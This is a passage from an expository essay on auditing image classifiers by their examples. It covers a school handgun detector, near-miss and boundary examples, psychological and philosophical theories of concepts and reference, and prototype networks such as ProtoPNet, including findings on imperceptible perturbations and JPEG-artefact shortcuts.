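| 31 to 70 | not a handgun | handgun |
| 71 to 100 | not a handgun | not a handgun |

Both classifiers rank pictures 1 to 12 as the best examples of "handgun", in the same order. An auditor who compared the two sets would find no difference, yet the classifiers disagree about 40 of the 100 pictures.

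An ordinary accuracy test might not distinguish the two classifiers either. Imagine a test set of 1,000 pictures in which 980 are clear cases that both classifiers get right. The other 20 come from the disputed band, and ten of them are handguns under the district's ruling. The strict classifier misses those ten, and the lenient one wrongly flags the other ten, so both are 99 percent accurate. Vidal and Ferry (2026) write in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that for many real tasks, several models predict almost equally well while relying on different features or structures.

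An auditor who can run a classifier on new pictures could find its cutoff in at most seven tries by starting in the middle of the series and halving the remaining range each time. This assumes that the answer changes only once between the pistol and the drill. The result would be two neighboring pictures, such as 30 and 31, with different labels, like the scores of 30 and 29 in the test-score example.

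### Winston's arch

A near miss is a non-member that differs from a member in one respect that matters. The term comes from Patrick Winston, who wrote a program at MIT around 1970 that learned concepts such as "arch" from drawings of toy blocks. A simplified lesson went like this:

1. The teacher shows an arch, with two upright blocks and a third lying across them. The program records the blocks and the relations between them.
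2. The teacher shows the same blocks with the third one on the ground and says that this is not an arch. The only important difference is that nothing holds up the third block, so the program changes "the uprights support it" to "the uprights *must* support it".
3. The teacher pushes the uprights together and again says that this is not an arch. The program adds that the uprights must not touch.
4. The teacher puts a wedge on top in place of the brick and says that this is an arch. The program no longer requires a brick there.

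Additional ordinary arches could not have replaced steps 2 and 3. The uprights support the top and stand apart in every ordinary arch, so the program could not have determined from such examples which of these facts were requirements.

The method depends heavily on the teacher. If a drawing has touching uprights and an unsupported top, the program cannot determine which difference disqualified it. Winston also gave the program a vocabulary that included "supports" and "touches", so the teacher knew which differences it could detect. An image classifier gets no such list, so an auditor may see only one difference between a real pistol and a toy with an orange tip when the network's features differ in hundreds of small ways.

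People learn from near misses too. In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison* (2016), Dedre Gentner and colleagues had children compare two model buildings, one steadied by a diagonal brace and one not. Children whose models were otherwise very similar were later more likely to steady a structure with a diagonal brace than children whose models differed in many ways.

A negative example must closely match a positive one to be useful. Rubi Hammer and colleagues argued in *Comparison Processes in Category Learning* (2008) that comparing two members of the same category is usually far more informative than comparing members of different categories. Most pairs from different categories, such as a handgun and a bicycle, differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals very little. They also found that people often fail to use all the information a comparison offers.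 An auditor who asks for "some negative examples" may therefore learn little from them.

### Showing people more than central examples

Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo made an influential attempt to go beyond central examples in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (2016). Their method first picks prototypes that together represent a data set as well as possible. It then picks "criticisms", which are data points that the prototypes represent badly. To find them, it calculates for each point x

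w(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ k(x, pⱼ)

where k measures similarity, the xᵢ are the n data points and the pⱼ are the m prototypes. The first term is the point's average similarity to the data, and the second is its average similarity to the prototypes. The method chooses points for which w is far from zero in either direction, with a bonus for choosing points that are unlike one another.

For example, suppose that of 100 pictures of handguns, 45 face left, 40 face right and 15 are half hidden by a hand. If similarity is 1 within each group and 0 between groups, and there are two prototypes, one facing each way, then w is 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05 for the left-facing handguns, −0.10 for the right-facing ones and 0.15 for the half-hidden ones. The first criticism is therefore a half-hidden handgun, which an auditor who saw only the prototypes would have missed.

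In a small pilot study, people sorted new pictures of animals into groups. They were right 87.5 percent of the time when they had seen prototypes and criticisms, 75 percent with prototypes alone, and about 55 percent with either random examples or all the pictures. The answers varied so widely that the difference between 87.5 and 75 percent is weak evidence that criticisms help.

Criticisms help with premise 4 of the argument for certification, since they show kinds of case that the prototypes leave out. But they are unusual members of a data set and need not lie near a classifier's boundary. In the example, the method used only pictures of handguns and a similarity measure that its designers chose, so it would pick the same half-hidden pistol whether or not the detector accepted drills.

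Other researchers choose examples by their position relative to the boundary. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, credit Doyle and colleagues with showing in 2004 that such examples often give more insight than the stored cases closest to the new one. Suppose a program predicts that a driver who had six drinks is over the legal limit. A similar driver who was over the limit after seven drinks is weak support for the prediction. One who was over the limit after five is much stronger support, because the new driver drank more. This argument works because everyone knows that drinking more makes a driver more likely to be over the limit, but pictures of handguns have no obvious equivalent of the number of drinks.

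Ford and Keane's own experiment favored central examples. They showed 98 English speakers handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, each with a network's answer and three training images of the digit the network had named. One group saw the images closest to the new one by the network's measure, and the other saw images close to the typical form of the named digit. Half of the network's 36 answers were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people rated these wrong answers 2.83 on average with the closest images and 2.49 with the typical ones. Both groups rated the right answers almost the same.

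This is compatible with the case for boundary examples because the task was different. The participants didn't know the script, so typical images taught them what each digit should look like, and they could compare those images with the disputed picture. A firearms instructor already knows what a typical pistol looks like and has to approve the detector before the disputed pictures exist. Typical examples might help a safety official reviewing an alert more than they help the auditor.

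The smallest change that alters a classifier's answer may also differ from the one a person would choose. Ford and Keane describe a study by Delaney and colleagues in which people edited misclassified images to explain the mistakes. Their edits were often larger than needed to change the classifier's answer, and they brought the images closer to typical members of the class. Two images on either side of the classifier's boundary may therefore look the same to the auditor, rather than like a handgun and a near miss. If they do, the auditor learns that the boundary is in an odd place but not what the classifier is responding to.

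Even a pair that is easy to read shows the boundary in only one place. Pictures 30 and 31 show where the strict classifier's boundary falls between a pistol and a drill, but a series from a pistol to a phone would need its own pair. Before October 2025, probably nobody would have thought to draw a series that ends with a student holding a bag of chips at a certain angle to the light. If a replica and a working pistol look identical from every side, no series of pictures can show the boundary between them.

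## Properties that examples do not show

A working pistol and a perfect replica can look the same in every picture because they differ in what they can do and why someone made them. Pictures also fail to show some properties for more ordinary reasons. An auditor needs to know the reason, because it determines whether more pictures, better instruments or something other than pictures would reveal the property.

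### Shared, invisible and absent properties

Suppose all twelve pictures stored in a handgun detector show a black gun in someone's hand. An auditor can see both properties but can't tell whether the detector requires both, one or neither. If the pictures share ten such properties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of requirements, and another picture that shares all ten would not rule out any of them. Testing the detector on a silver pistol lying on a bench would be more useful, because if the detector accepts it, neither the color nor the hand is required.

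Other properties are in the picture but not visible on the screen. Suppose a photograph is stored at 4,000 by 3,000 pixels and the auditor's screen shows it at 400 by 300, so each pixel on the screen averages 100 original pixels. A faint pattern of lighter and darker pixels that one camera leaves on every photograph could vanish in the averaging, but a classifier that works on the full-size picture would still receive it. Enlarging the picture may not help if the pattern is too faint for people to see. One network, for example, relied on compression artefacts that people could not see. The auditor could look for such a pattern with software, or remove it and check whether the label changes.

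Some properties, such as being counterfeit, do not appear in a picture at all. A banknote is counterfeit if someone made it without authority to pass as real money. A forger with the official paper, ink and plates could print a counterfeit that matches a genuine note in every physical respect. Many legal categories also depend on facts that a picture does not show. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, recalls serving on a London jury in a case of receiving stolen goods. The judge explained that the jury had to be sure that the accused possessed the property, that someone had previously stolen it, and that the accused knew this. A photograph of the accused beside a television might help establish possession, but it would not show whether the television was stolen, since stolen televisions look like any others.

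When a concept depends on an object's history, purpose or cause, this also limits how accurate any image classifier can be. A classifier that computes its label from the picture alone, by a fixed procedure, must give two identical pictures the same label. Suppose a set of pictures contains working pistols and replicas that look exactly alike, and 30 percent are replicas. However much the classifier trains on pictures, the best it can do is label them all "working pistol" and be wrong 30 percent of the time.

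### What holds a category together

Some psychologists think ordinary concepts depend on hidden relations much more often than people realize. In 1985, Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin asked why some groups of things form a sensible category and others don't. Robins and ostriches belong together as birds, but nobody has a use for a category of red things that weigh less than a kilogram.

Murphy and Medin objected to explaining sensible categories by the resemblance of their members, because resemblance depends on which properties count and how much. Goodman made the same objection to similarity. People notice that some properties tend to occur together, such as wings and feathers, but far too many do for anyone to notice them all, so experience alone does not settle which properties count. Murphy and Medin argued that people mostly pick out the combinations they can explain. If so, people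 find the members of a category similar partly because they already understand what connects them. Medin and Rips make a related point about experiments in which people learn new features to tell categories apart. In that sense, they write, similarity is "the byproduct, not the cause, of category learning".

Murphy and Medin's alternative became known as the theory-theory. On this view, people put something in a category when the category explains what they observe. In one of their examples, a guest at a party jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and the others conclude that the guest is drunk because drunkenness would explain the jump. Jumping into pools is probably not part of anyone's concept of drunkenness, and the guest need not resemble other drunk people.

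Hampton compares the change from resemblance to explanation with the progress of medicine. Doctors first group patients by their symptoms, and some patients are borderline because they have only a few. When researchers find an infection that causes the symptoms, doctors can test for it instead. The test may then show clearly that a patient with hardly any symptoms has the disease, or that a patient with all of them does not.

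The relations between features matter too. In *Concepts in human adults*, Hampton describes a car with a clockwork motor that drives only the windshield wipers and fuel that heats the passenger compartment, while sails pull the car along. A checklist of features would include the motor and fuel but would not show that they do the wrong jobs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Theory-Theory of Concepts* gives another reason for dissatisfaction with prototypes, which is that they adjust passively to whatever a person encounters and so leave little room for deliberately revising a concept.

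### Raccoons, skunks and coffeepots

In experiments published in 1989, the psychologist Frank Keil tested whether children rely on such beliefs. In the best-known ones, children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade heard stories with pictures. In one, doctors shaved a raccoon, dyed its fur black, bleached a white stripe down its back and put a sac of smelly liquid inside its body. The children saw a picture of the result, which looked just like a skunk, and had to say whether the animal was a skunk or a raccoon.

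Most of the kindergartners said the animal was now a skunk, most of the fourth graders said it was still a raccoon, and the second graders were in between. Keil also told stories about artifacts, such as a coffeepot that someone turned into a bird feeder. Children of all ages mostly agreed that it had become a bird feeder.

In another set of stories, scientists discovered hidden facts about an animal instead of changing it. An animal that looked and behaved like a horse had the insides of a cow, and its parents and babies were cows. Again, older children were more likely to judge the animal by these facts.

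Even the youngest children didn't rely on appearance alone. When Keil told them about a horse in a zebra costume, they said it was still a horse, and they didn't accept that a porcupine could become a cactus. They seemed to have some idea of which changes can make something a different kind of thing, but not yet the idea that surgery can't turn one kind of animal into another.

The difference between raccoons and coffeepots matters for the gun detector because a handgun is an artifact. If a gunsmith altered a starting pistol to fire bullets, most people would presumably call it a handgun, whatever its manufacturer intended. An artifact's current function seems to matter more than its origin. But a picture may not show its function either, since the alteration could be entirely inside the barrel.

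### Rips's transformed animal

Lance Rips looked for the same effect in adults, also in 1989. One of his stories described a sorp, a creature with feathers and two wings that ate seeds and berries and nested in trees. Toxic waste then changed its body until it looked and behaved like an insect. It later mated with an ordinary sorp, and their offspring were ordinary sorps. Participants rated whether the changed creature was more similar to a bird or an insect, more typical of one or the other, and more likely to *be* one or the other.

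On a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind), the average rating was about 7.1 for typicality but only 4.5 for membership. People thought the creature was more typical of an insect but slightly more likely to be a bird. In other stories, the change was a normal part of growing up, and participants judged the young creature before it changed. They rated it more typical of the kind it looked like (3.2) but slightly more likely to belong to the kind it would become (5.8). If people judged membership by resemblance alone, the two ratings in each case should have been on the same side of the midpoint.

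The membership averages were both close to the midpoint of 5.5, which might mean that people were unsure or that they disagreed. Hampton and two colleagues repeated the experiment to find out which, and *Concepts in human adults* summarizes the results. When students judged both typicality and membership, as in Rips's study, 17 consistently said that the poisoned animals had not changed kind and 12 said that they had. When other students judged only membership, the majority reversed, with 8 saying that the animals had not changed kind and 19 saying that they had.

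Answering both questions may have encouraged people to answer them differently, and so exaggerated Rips's result. In a third experiment, students chose the new kind 84 percent of the time after a change, or 95 percent if the story didn't mention the offspring. The offspring therefore mattered, but far too little to outweigh everything else.

Hampton and colleagues think many of the people who said the bird had become an insect inferred that such a great change in appearance and behavior must have altered the animal's inner workings. They would then be reasoning about hidden causes rather than going by looks, as the theory-theory predicts, but reaching the opposite answer from the one Rips expected.

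### Zebras and water

A simpler case from Hampton's research is harder for the theory-theory to explain. Students read about a creature whose parents were both zebras. Because of an experimental diet during its development, it looked and behaved just like a horse and was a uniform brown. Only a third of the students agreed that it was really a zebra.

Hampton planned to establish that superficial features don't matter when the supposedly defining ones are clearly present or absent, and then to test whether they matter in unclear cases, such as a device like an umbrella for keeping acorns and twigs off people at a picnic. The experiment never properly reached the second stage, because superficial features kept affecting the answers in the supposedly clear cases, even after four repetitions with better materials and instructions.

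Most educated people know that water's hidden chemical basis is H₂O, but neither the presence of H₂O in a liquid nor its estimated proportion accounts well for whether people call the liquid water. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, asked people how much H₂O they thought various liquids contained, including some that people call "water" and some that they don't. People thought that tea, which they don't call water, contains a larger share of H₂O than swamp water does. *Water Is Not H2O* reports four experiments with 159 undergraduates in all and concludes only that beliefs about essences may not fully explain how people judge category membership.

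The linguist Barbara Abbott objected that people call tea "tea" rather than "water" because that name is more useful for something they drink for its flavor. They would still agree that a cup of tea is mostly water. Her objection seems right, and it weakens the evidence about what water *is*. But an auditor also wants to know which things people would put under a label, and Malt's results show that composition is a poor guide to that.

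Tobia, Newman and Knobe suggest in *Water is and is not H2O* that people have two criteria for categories like water, one based on superficial properties, such as being clear and drinkable, and the other on deeper causal properties. A liquid can therefore be water in one sense and not in the other, and context affects which criterion people apply. Tobia (2017) describes studies of genetically modified organisms and of graduate students at elite universities that extend these findings. If this account is right, some of the experiments disagree because their questions drew on different criteria.

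### What is left of the theory-theory

The results suggest that origins, causes and functions affect what people count as a member of a category, to a degree that depends on the category, the question and the person. The evidence is clearly against the stronger claim that people decide membership by a hidden essence and treat appearance only as a clue to it, because too many people called the offspring of zebras something else.

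What people believe about these causes is also uncertain. One proposal is that they believe in an essence without knowing what it is. Medin and Rips cite an experiment in which people learned artificial categories whose members shared no single feature, yet still believed that each category had a defining property. The philosopher Michael Strevens offers a simpler account, in which people assume only that something causes each typical property of a kind, not that one thing causes them all. Medin and Rips disagree with each other about which account is better.

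These properties may not refute theories based on resemblance. In *Concepts as Prototypes*, Hampton argues that psychologists can add causal relations to a prototype, so that something with the right features in the wrong relations is a poor match. Hampton also distinguishes "deep" from "surface" similarity. Two mushrooms may look nearly the same although one is tasty and the other deadly. If a subtle detail of their shape predicts which is which, a cook can weight that detail very heavily, and the two mushrooms are then not very similar.

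This is a reasonable defense of similarity. But if the resemblance that matters for a category is deep, an inspector may not be able to judge it from a picture. The inspector's sense of similarity may then not match the category, and the classifier's measure of similarity may not match it either.

### How samples can fix what a word refers to

Hilary Putnam's essay "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) describes how samples could determine what a word applies to even if nobody can tell what that is. Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its inhabitants call the clear, drinkable, tasteless liquid in their lakes and taps "water", but instead of H₂O it has a long chemical formula that Putnam abbreviates as XYZ.

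1. In 1750, nobody on either planet knew any chemistry that could tell the two liquids apart.
2. A person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could therefore have had all the same beliefs and experiences connected with "water".
3. But the Earth word referred to H₂O, and the Twin Earth word referred to XYZ.
4. So what was in people's minds did not determine what the word referred to.

Step 3 is the controversial one. Putnam supports it with an account of how people introduce such words. Someone points to a sample and in effect says that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as this. Something is then water if it is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people around the speaker call water. Scientists may need centuries to find out what being the same liquid requires.

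Putnam makes the same point about gold. In Archimedes' time, there could have been pieces of metal that nobody could distinguish from gold but that modern chemists could. Putnam says Archimedes would have been wrong to call such a piece gold, because it was not the same metal as the samples of real gold that fixed the word's meaning.

The samples fixed the extension of "gold" but did not certify anyone's judgments about it. Archimedes could have inspected every sample in Syracuse and still not known what made them all gold. In Putnam's account, the rule that extends the samples to new cases comes from the world, and nobody needs to have written it down, whereas the leaf classifier's stored examples fixed its answers through a distance that a programmer had specified.

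The psychological findings are some evidence against Putnam's account but don't refute it. Hampton explains that competent speakers can't all be wrong about what a cat is if the concept is just the information most of them share, but they could all be wrong if it depends on a class of things in the world. Putnam can therefore say that people who call the zebras' offspring a horse are mistaken.

Putnam also thought that ordinary speakers rely on experts to tell elms from beeches or gold from imitations. People do this only partly. In studies that Hampton describes, students were not very willing to give up their own classification when an expert disagreed. People asked whether a genetically modified salmon was still a salmon deferred to biologists but also, less strongly, to shoppers.

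### The qua problem

Pointing to a sample doesn't show which of its properties matter. A glass of water is a sample of water, but also of liquids, drinks, transparent things and hydrogen compounds. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because the glass could be taken as a sample of any of these. Soames (2006) holds in *Is H2O a Liquid, or Water a Gas?* that "water" designates a kind and "is water" applies to instances of that kind. But a glass of water belongs to many kinds with different instances. Steam, for example, is an instance of the compound H₂O but not of any liquid.

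Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who made the problem well known, replied that the person who introduces a word must have some description in mind, such as "this animal" or "this liquid", which rules out many of the kinds the word could refer to. But this makes reference depend more on descriptions and less on the sample, and part of the appeal of Putnam's account was that a word could refer correctly even if the speaker's descriptions were poor. "This liquid" also doesn't settle whether the word refers to pure H₂O or to H₂O with the minerals found in a lake.

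Another reply is to use more samples, including things the word does not apply to. If someone calls lake water and rainwater "water" but not wine or oil, the word can't apply to all liquids. This helps, but any finite set of samples and non-samples still fits more than one kind.

People chose the samples of water because they were clear, drinkable and good at putting out fires, so the relevant kind could also be the one whose nature explains those properties. H₂O is then a better candidate than "transparent thing", which explains very little. This works only if a single kind explains the properties. Putnam himself noted that "jade" applies to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look and feel alike but have different compositions.

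The philosopher Joseph LaPorte accepts that samples sometimes don't settle what a word applies to. Before chemists distinguished heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, speakers had no reason to decide whether it counted as water. On LaPorte's view, scientists who settle such a question make the word more precise rather than simply discovering what it always meant, much as astronomers did when they ruled on Pluto. This seems the most plausible account of at least some cases.

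The twelve pictures of handguns have the same problem, because each also shows a firearm, a weapon, a metal object and something that would frighten people in a school. The people who chose the pictures presumably had the word "handgun" in mind, which excludes most of these other categories. Pictures of rifles labeled "not a handgun" would help rule out "firearm". But appealing to explanation helps less here than with water, because handguns share a function rather than a chemical nature. Whether a jammed pistol or a pistol-shaped lighter counts as a handgun depends on how people describe that function.

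### Flies, pellets and the disjunction problem

Putnam's theory concerns words that people use. On a simpler theory, which might seem to suit detectors, a signal means whatever causes it and so can never be wrong. For example, a frog has nerve cells that respond both when a fly passes and when an experimenter throws a small dark pellet, and the frog snaps at either one. The cells' activity might mean "fly", but on this theory it means "fly or pellet", so the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

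If any detector's signal refers by definition to whatever sets the detector off, the detector can't make mistakes. A false alarm is something that sets it off but that the signal doesn't refer to, and a miss is something the signal refers to that doesn't set it off, so the definition rules out both. The Kenwood High School alert, which a bag of chips set off, would have been a correct report of "a gun or a bag of chips". Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

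Fred Dretske's first answer, in 1981, was to separate learning from later use. While someone is learning a concept, a teacher makes sure that only the right things set off the signal, and this fixes what it means. If a pellet sets it off later, that is an error. Fodor objected that a pellet would have set off the signal during learning too, if one had come along. The signal therefore indicated "fly or pellet" all along, even though only flies appeared.

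Dretske's answer may work better for a classifier trained on labeled pictures than for a frog. If the network had called a bag of chips a gun during training, the label would have marked this as an error, and the training program would have adjusted the network's weights. The training procedure therefore treats guns and bags differently even if no bag appears. But this answer depends on the people who wrote the labels, so the pictures and the network alone no longer settle the meaning.

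Fodor's own answer was that errors depend on correct uses, but not the reverse. On a dark night, someone may see a horse and think "cow". According to Fodor, that happens only because cows make people think "cow" and the horse looked like one. If cows stopped having this effect, horses would stop having it too, but people could learn never to mistake horses for cows and still recognize cows. So "cow" means cow and not "cow or horse".

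Flies and pellets both set off the frog's signal because they are small, dark and moving, and neither effect seems to depend on the other. Fodor accepted his theory's awkward implication that the signal probably means something like "small dark thing", so the frog that snaps at a pellet isn't wrong about what is there. If a gun detector responds to any dark, angular object near a hand, the theory may similarly imply that its internal signal means only that. Finding out would require knowing how the network's responses depend on one another, which pictures of handguns can't show.

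In Ruth Millikan's theory, the signal's content depends instead on the systems that use it and the conditions that explain their past success. The frog's digestive system has benefited from the signal only when it led to food, not merely to something small and dark. On this view, the signal means that food is present, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. Critics reply that this history doesn't settle whether the signal means "fly", "frog food" or "edible insect", because the same events involved all three.

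On Millikan's theory, the content of a gun detector's alert depends on how the people who receive it use it. If police officers act on alerts directly, an alert succeeds when there is a gun. If reviewers look at every alert first, it may succeed when the scene is worth checking. Omnilert gave a similar defense of its system after the Kenwood alert. The same network could therefore send alerts with different contents to two schools that use them differently.

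### Cappelen and Dever on what AI labels mean

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply this kind of reasoning to artificial intelligence in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses bank loan applicants. It labels one applicant "high risk", and the bank refuses the loan. Cappelen and Dever ask whether the output means that the applicant is a high risk or is only a number that people choose to read that way.

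Cappelen and Dever argue that an AI system's labels can get their meaning from facts outside the program, such as how people introduced the label, what it was connected with in training, and what the system's outputs are for. Similarly, externalists such as Putnam and Saul Kripke hold that a person's word can refer to gold or to a historical figure because of its connections with samples and other speakers, even if the person's own beliefs are mostly wrong. Cappelen and Dever therefore think it is usually a mistake to look for a label's meaning inside the program, as many people would, by asking which features it uses and whether they have anything to do with risk.

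Existing theories often mention things that a program may not have, such as a speaker's intention to use a word as others do. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose to generalize these theories by keeping what makes reference possible and dropping what is specific to humans. They don't claim that one theory already covers every case.

A simple change to the gun detector supports part of their argument. Suppose an engineer swaps two labels on the display, so that the output formerly labeled "handgun" now reads "phone", and vice versa. The network's weights and stored pictures stay the same. Yet when a pistol appears and the screen shows "phone", the natural description is that the system has given a wrong answer, not that "phone" now means handgun. At least some of the output's meaning must therefore come from outside the network.

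A critic could reply that this meaning is only borrowed, like that of a printed sign. The word on the display means handgun because English speakers use it that way, which doesn't establish what the signal inside the network means. Cappelen and Dever could answer that people borrow most of their words too. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by the word "elm". But the objection shows that a display and an internal signal could have different contents. Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Concepts and Cognitive Science*, propose a comparable separation for people, treating a concept as a simple representation linked to several kinds of structure.

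### A correct label on the wrong set

For an auditor, the practical consequence is that a label can refer to exactly the right things while the classifier applies it to many wrong ones. Suppose that a detector's label means "handgun" for the reasons Cappelen and Dever give, and that it processes 10,000 frames of video:

| | Handgun in the frame | No handgun in the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9 | 30 |
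| No alert | 1 | 9,960 |

About 77 percent of the detector's 39 alerts are false, and it has missed one of ten guns. If the label meant whatever triggers the detector, every alert would be correct and there would be no misses. These count as errors only because the label means "gun", and the fact that it has this meaning is not evidence that the detector makes few errors.

A label can also refer to a different category from the intended one. If the school district decides that realistic replicas should trigger alerts, an alert for a replica is wrong under the label "handgun" but correct for the district's purposes. An auditor could therefore truthfully write "the label means handgun" about a detector that raises more than three false alarms for every gun it finds and whose label does not match the category the district wants detected.

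## Stored prototypes in neural networks

A programmer chose length and width as the leaf classifier's features, so anyone could measure a leaf and work out its label. A neural network learns its own features during training, often hundreds of them, and they have no names. ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that Chen and colleagues built, combines such features with stored examples. Most later prototype networks follow its design.

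### From a photograph to a vote

ProtoPNet classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. A program resizes the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels.
2. An encoder, which is a neural network that first learned from a large general collection of photographs, turns it into a grid of 7 by 7 patches. Each patch is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, and therefore a point in latent space.
3. The network measures the distance from each of the 49 patches to each of the 2,000 stored prototypes.
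4. For each prototype, it converts the distance of the closest patch into a similarity score.
5. It multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

The similarity score for a prototype p is

g(p) = max over patches z of log[(‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε)]

Here ‖z − p‖² is the squared straight-line distance between the patch and the prototype, and ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the distance is 0. If ε is 0.0001, a patch identical to the prototype scores about 9.2, a patch at a squared distance of 0.02 scores about 3.9, and a patch at a squared distance of 10 scores about 0.1. With that ε, the clay-colored sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 would correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

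The weights in step 5 start at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between it and every other species. The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes the negative ones toward 0, so that the vote depends mainly on what a bird resembles rather than on what it doesn't resemble. In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 against a stored head and 4.392 against a stored wing of that species. With weights of 1, these two prototypes would add about 10.9 to the species' total.

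Prototypes lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points when Chen and colleagues tested six encoders with and without them on photographs cropped to the bird. The prototype versions were right 76.1 to 80.2 percent of the time, and two of the encoders did better with prototypes than without. Adding up the scores of three prototype networks raised accuracy to 84.8 percent.

Anyone with the stored numbers could repeat steps 3 to 5 with a calculator. The arithmetic resembles that of exemplar models in psychology, but the distances depend on the encoder in step 2, which has far too many weights for anyone to read. So an inspector who knows the formula still doesn't know which differences between two pictures put their points far apart.

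Chen and colleagues looked for signs that the distances make sense to people. Of the prototypes they examined, one had nearest patches that were all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and another had nearest patches that were all yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers. They report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same thing, and that the exceptions are mostly background patches, which a program can remove. This is some evidence for premise 3 of the argument for certification, that what resembles the examples for the inspector also resembles them for the classifier. But the nearest patches are a prototype's best matches, so they provide little evidence about where the category ends.

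### Concepts defined by their prototypes

Colamonaco and colleagues make the strongest current claim for inspection. They start from concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts such as "metal" or "gray hair" and then use only those concepts to predict a final label. Users can read each concept's name but can't see what makes the model apply it. For example, the model might apply "has stripes" because of a background texture.

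Colamonaco and colleagues link every concept to prototypes through a table. Each row contains a prototype's image and its concepts, such as "small", "cyan", "sphere" and "metal" for an image of a ball. To classify a picture, the system cuts it into parts and blacks out everything outside each part. An encoder compares each part with all the prototypes and produces probabilities that add up to 1. The part receives the concepts of the most similar prototypes, weighted by those probabilities, and the system rounds each concept to yes or no.

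If only two prototypes have "red" in their rows, Colamonaco and colleagues define the concept as

red ⟺ (looks like x₁) or (looks like x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two images. On this account the images don't just illustrate what the network means by "red". They *are* its meaning, and an inspector can read it from the table.

This would fail if a prototype's stored numbers contained information that its image did not show. To prevent that, the system turns the stored numbers e into an image, turns the image back into numbers, and uses only the result:

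e′ = f_enc(f_image(e))

Any information missing from the image is lost in the process. Halfway through training, the system also replaces each prototype's image with the most similar part of a real training image and then keeps it fixed, so inspectors see real pictures rather than blurry reconstructions. Together, these steps support premise 1, that the displayed examples are the ones the classifier uses, better than ProtoPNet does.

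The system is about as accurate as an ordinary concept bottleneck model, except on faces:

| Pictures | Concept accuracy with prototypes | Concept accuracy without | Final accuracy with prototypes | Final accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of colored digits | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Celebrity faces | 78.5% | 81.3% | 83.0% | 84.0% |
| Birds | 90.0% | 89.9% | 63.4% | 63.6% |

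The bird result supports inspection less than the other two do. For birds, the system worked on lists of numbers that another network had computed from the photographs. Its prototypes were therefore also lists of numbers, so the guarantee about hidden information doesn't apply to anything a person could look at.

Colamonaco and colleagues also tested whether people could repair a network by editing its table. They mislabeled 30 percent of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30 percent of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then had an image of one digit and the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labeled test pictures from 92.9 to 96.9 percent. Correcting their labels raised it slightly more, from 92.8 to 97.8 percent.

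This is an advantage over a network that someone would have to retrain. However, the planted errors were easy to see, since almost anyone would notice a 3 labeled as a 1. The paper offers sample rows from the tables as evidence on whether humans can verify what the concepts mean, but it reports no test with human inspectors. It therefore doesn't show how many errors a person would catch among the 120 prototypes for faces, or whether that person could then predict how the network would label a new face.

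A neural encoder still computes whether an input "looks like" the prototype. Turning the prototype into an image and back limits what the stored example can contain, but not which image features the encoder counts toward resemblance. A pattern too faint for people to see can pass through both conversions and affect every comparison.

The formula for the probabilities raises another difficulty:

q(j) = exp(sim(z, eⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ))

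Here sim(z, eⱼ) is the similarity of the image part z to prototype j. Only the differences between similarities affect the probabilities, so similarities of 2, 1 and 0 to three prototypes give 67, 24 and 9 percent, and so do similarities of −8, −9 and −10. An object unlike anything in the table still receives the concepts of the most similar prototype, much as the leaf classifier without a cutoff labeled a postcard as a leaf. "Looks like x₁" therefore means "looks more like x₁ than like the other prototypes", so the images for "red" are only part of the definition. In one data set the system learned an empty black prototype for parts with nothing in them, which helps with blanks but not with unfamiliar objects.

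### Whether people and networks see the same resemblance

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested premise 3 on ProtoPNet in both directions in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* They argued that people can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the network gives two image patches a high similarity score exactly when the patches look similar to a person.

They first looked for patches that the network rates as similar but people don't. They took photographs in which the network had correctly matched a stored bird's head to the head of the bird pictured. Then they changed some pixels by at most 8 levels on a 255-level scale, too little for people to notice, to raise the match score of a different part of the photograph. In one case, the network then matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the real head. The network still classified the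 species correctly in every altered photograph.

Such changes would hardly ever happen by accident, because someone has to calculate them from the network's weights, but they show that two patches can be very close in latent space without looking alike.

The other experiment is more worrying for an auditor because it requires no attack. JPEG compression shrinks image files and leaves marks that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random, heavily compressed all the training pictures of those species, and left the rest alone. They trained three ProtoPNets on the resulting dataset, then compared the networks' scores for compressed and original versions of test pictures of those 100 species.

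The matches looked sensible for the compressed pictures. For example, the network matched a head to a head. When Hoffmann and colleagues gave the network the original versions, which looked the same to people, the scores of the same prototypes fell sharply, and so did accuracy. The network had evidently learned to use the compression marks, which alone ruled out half the species in the training data.

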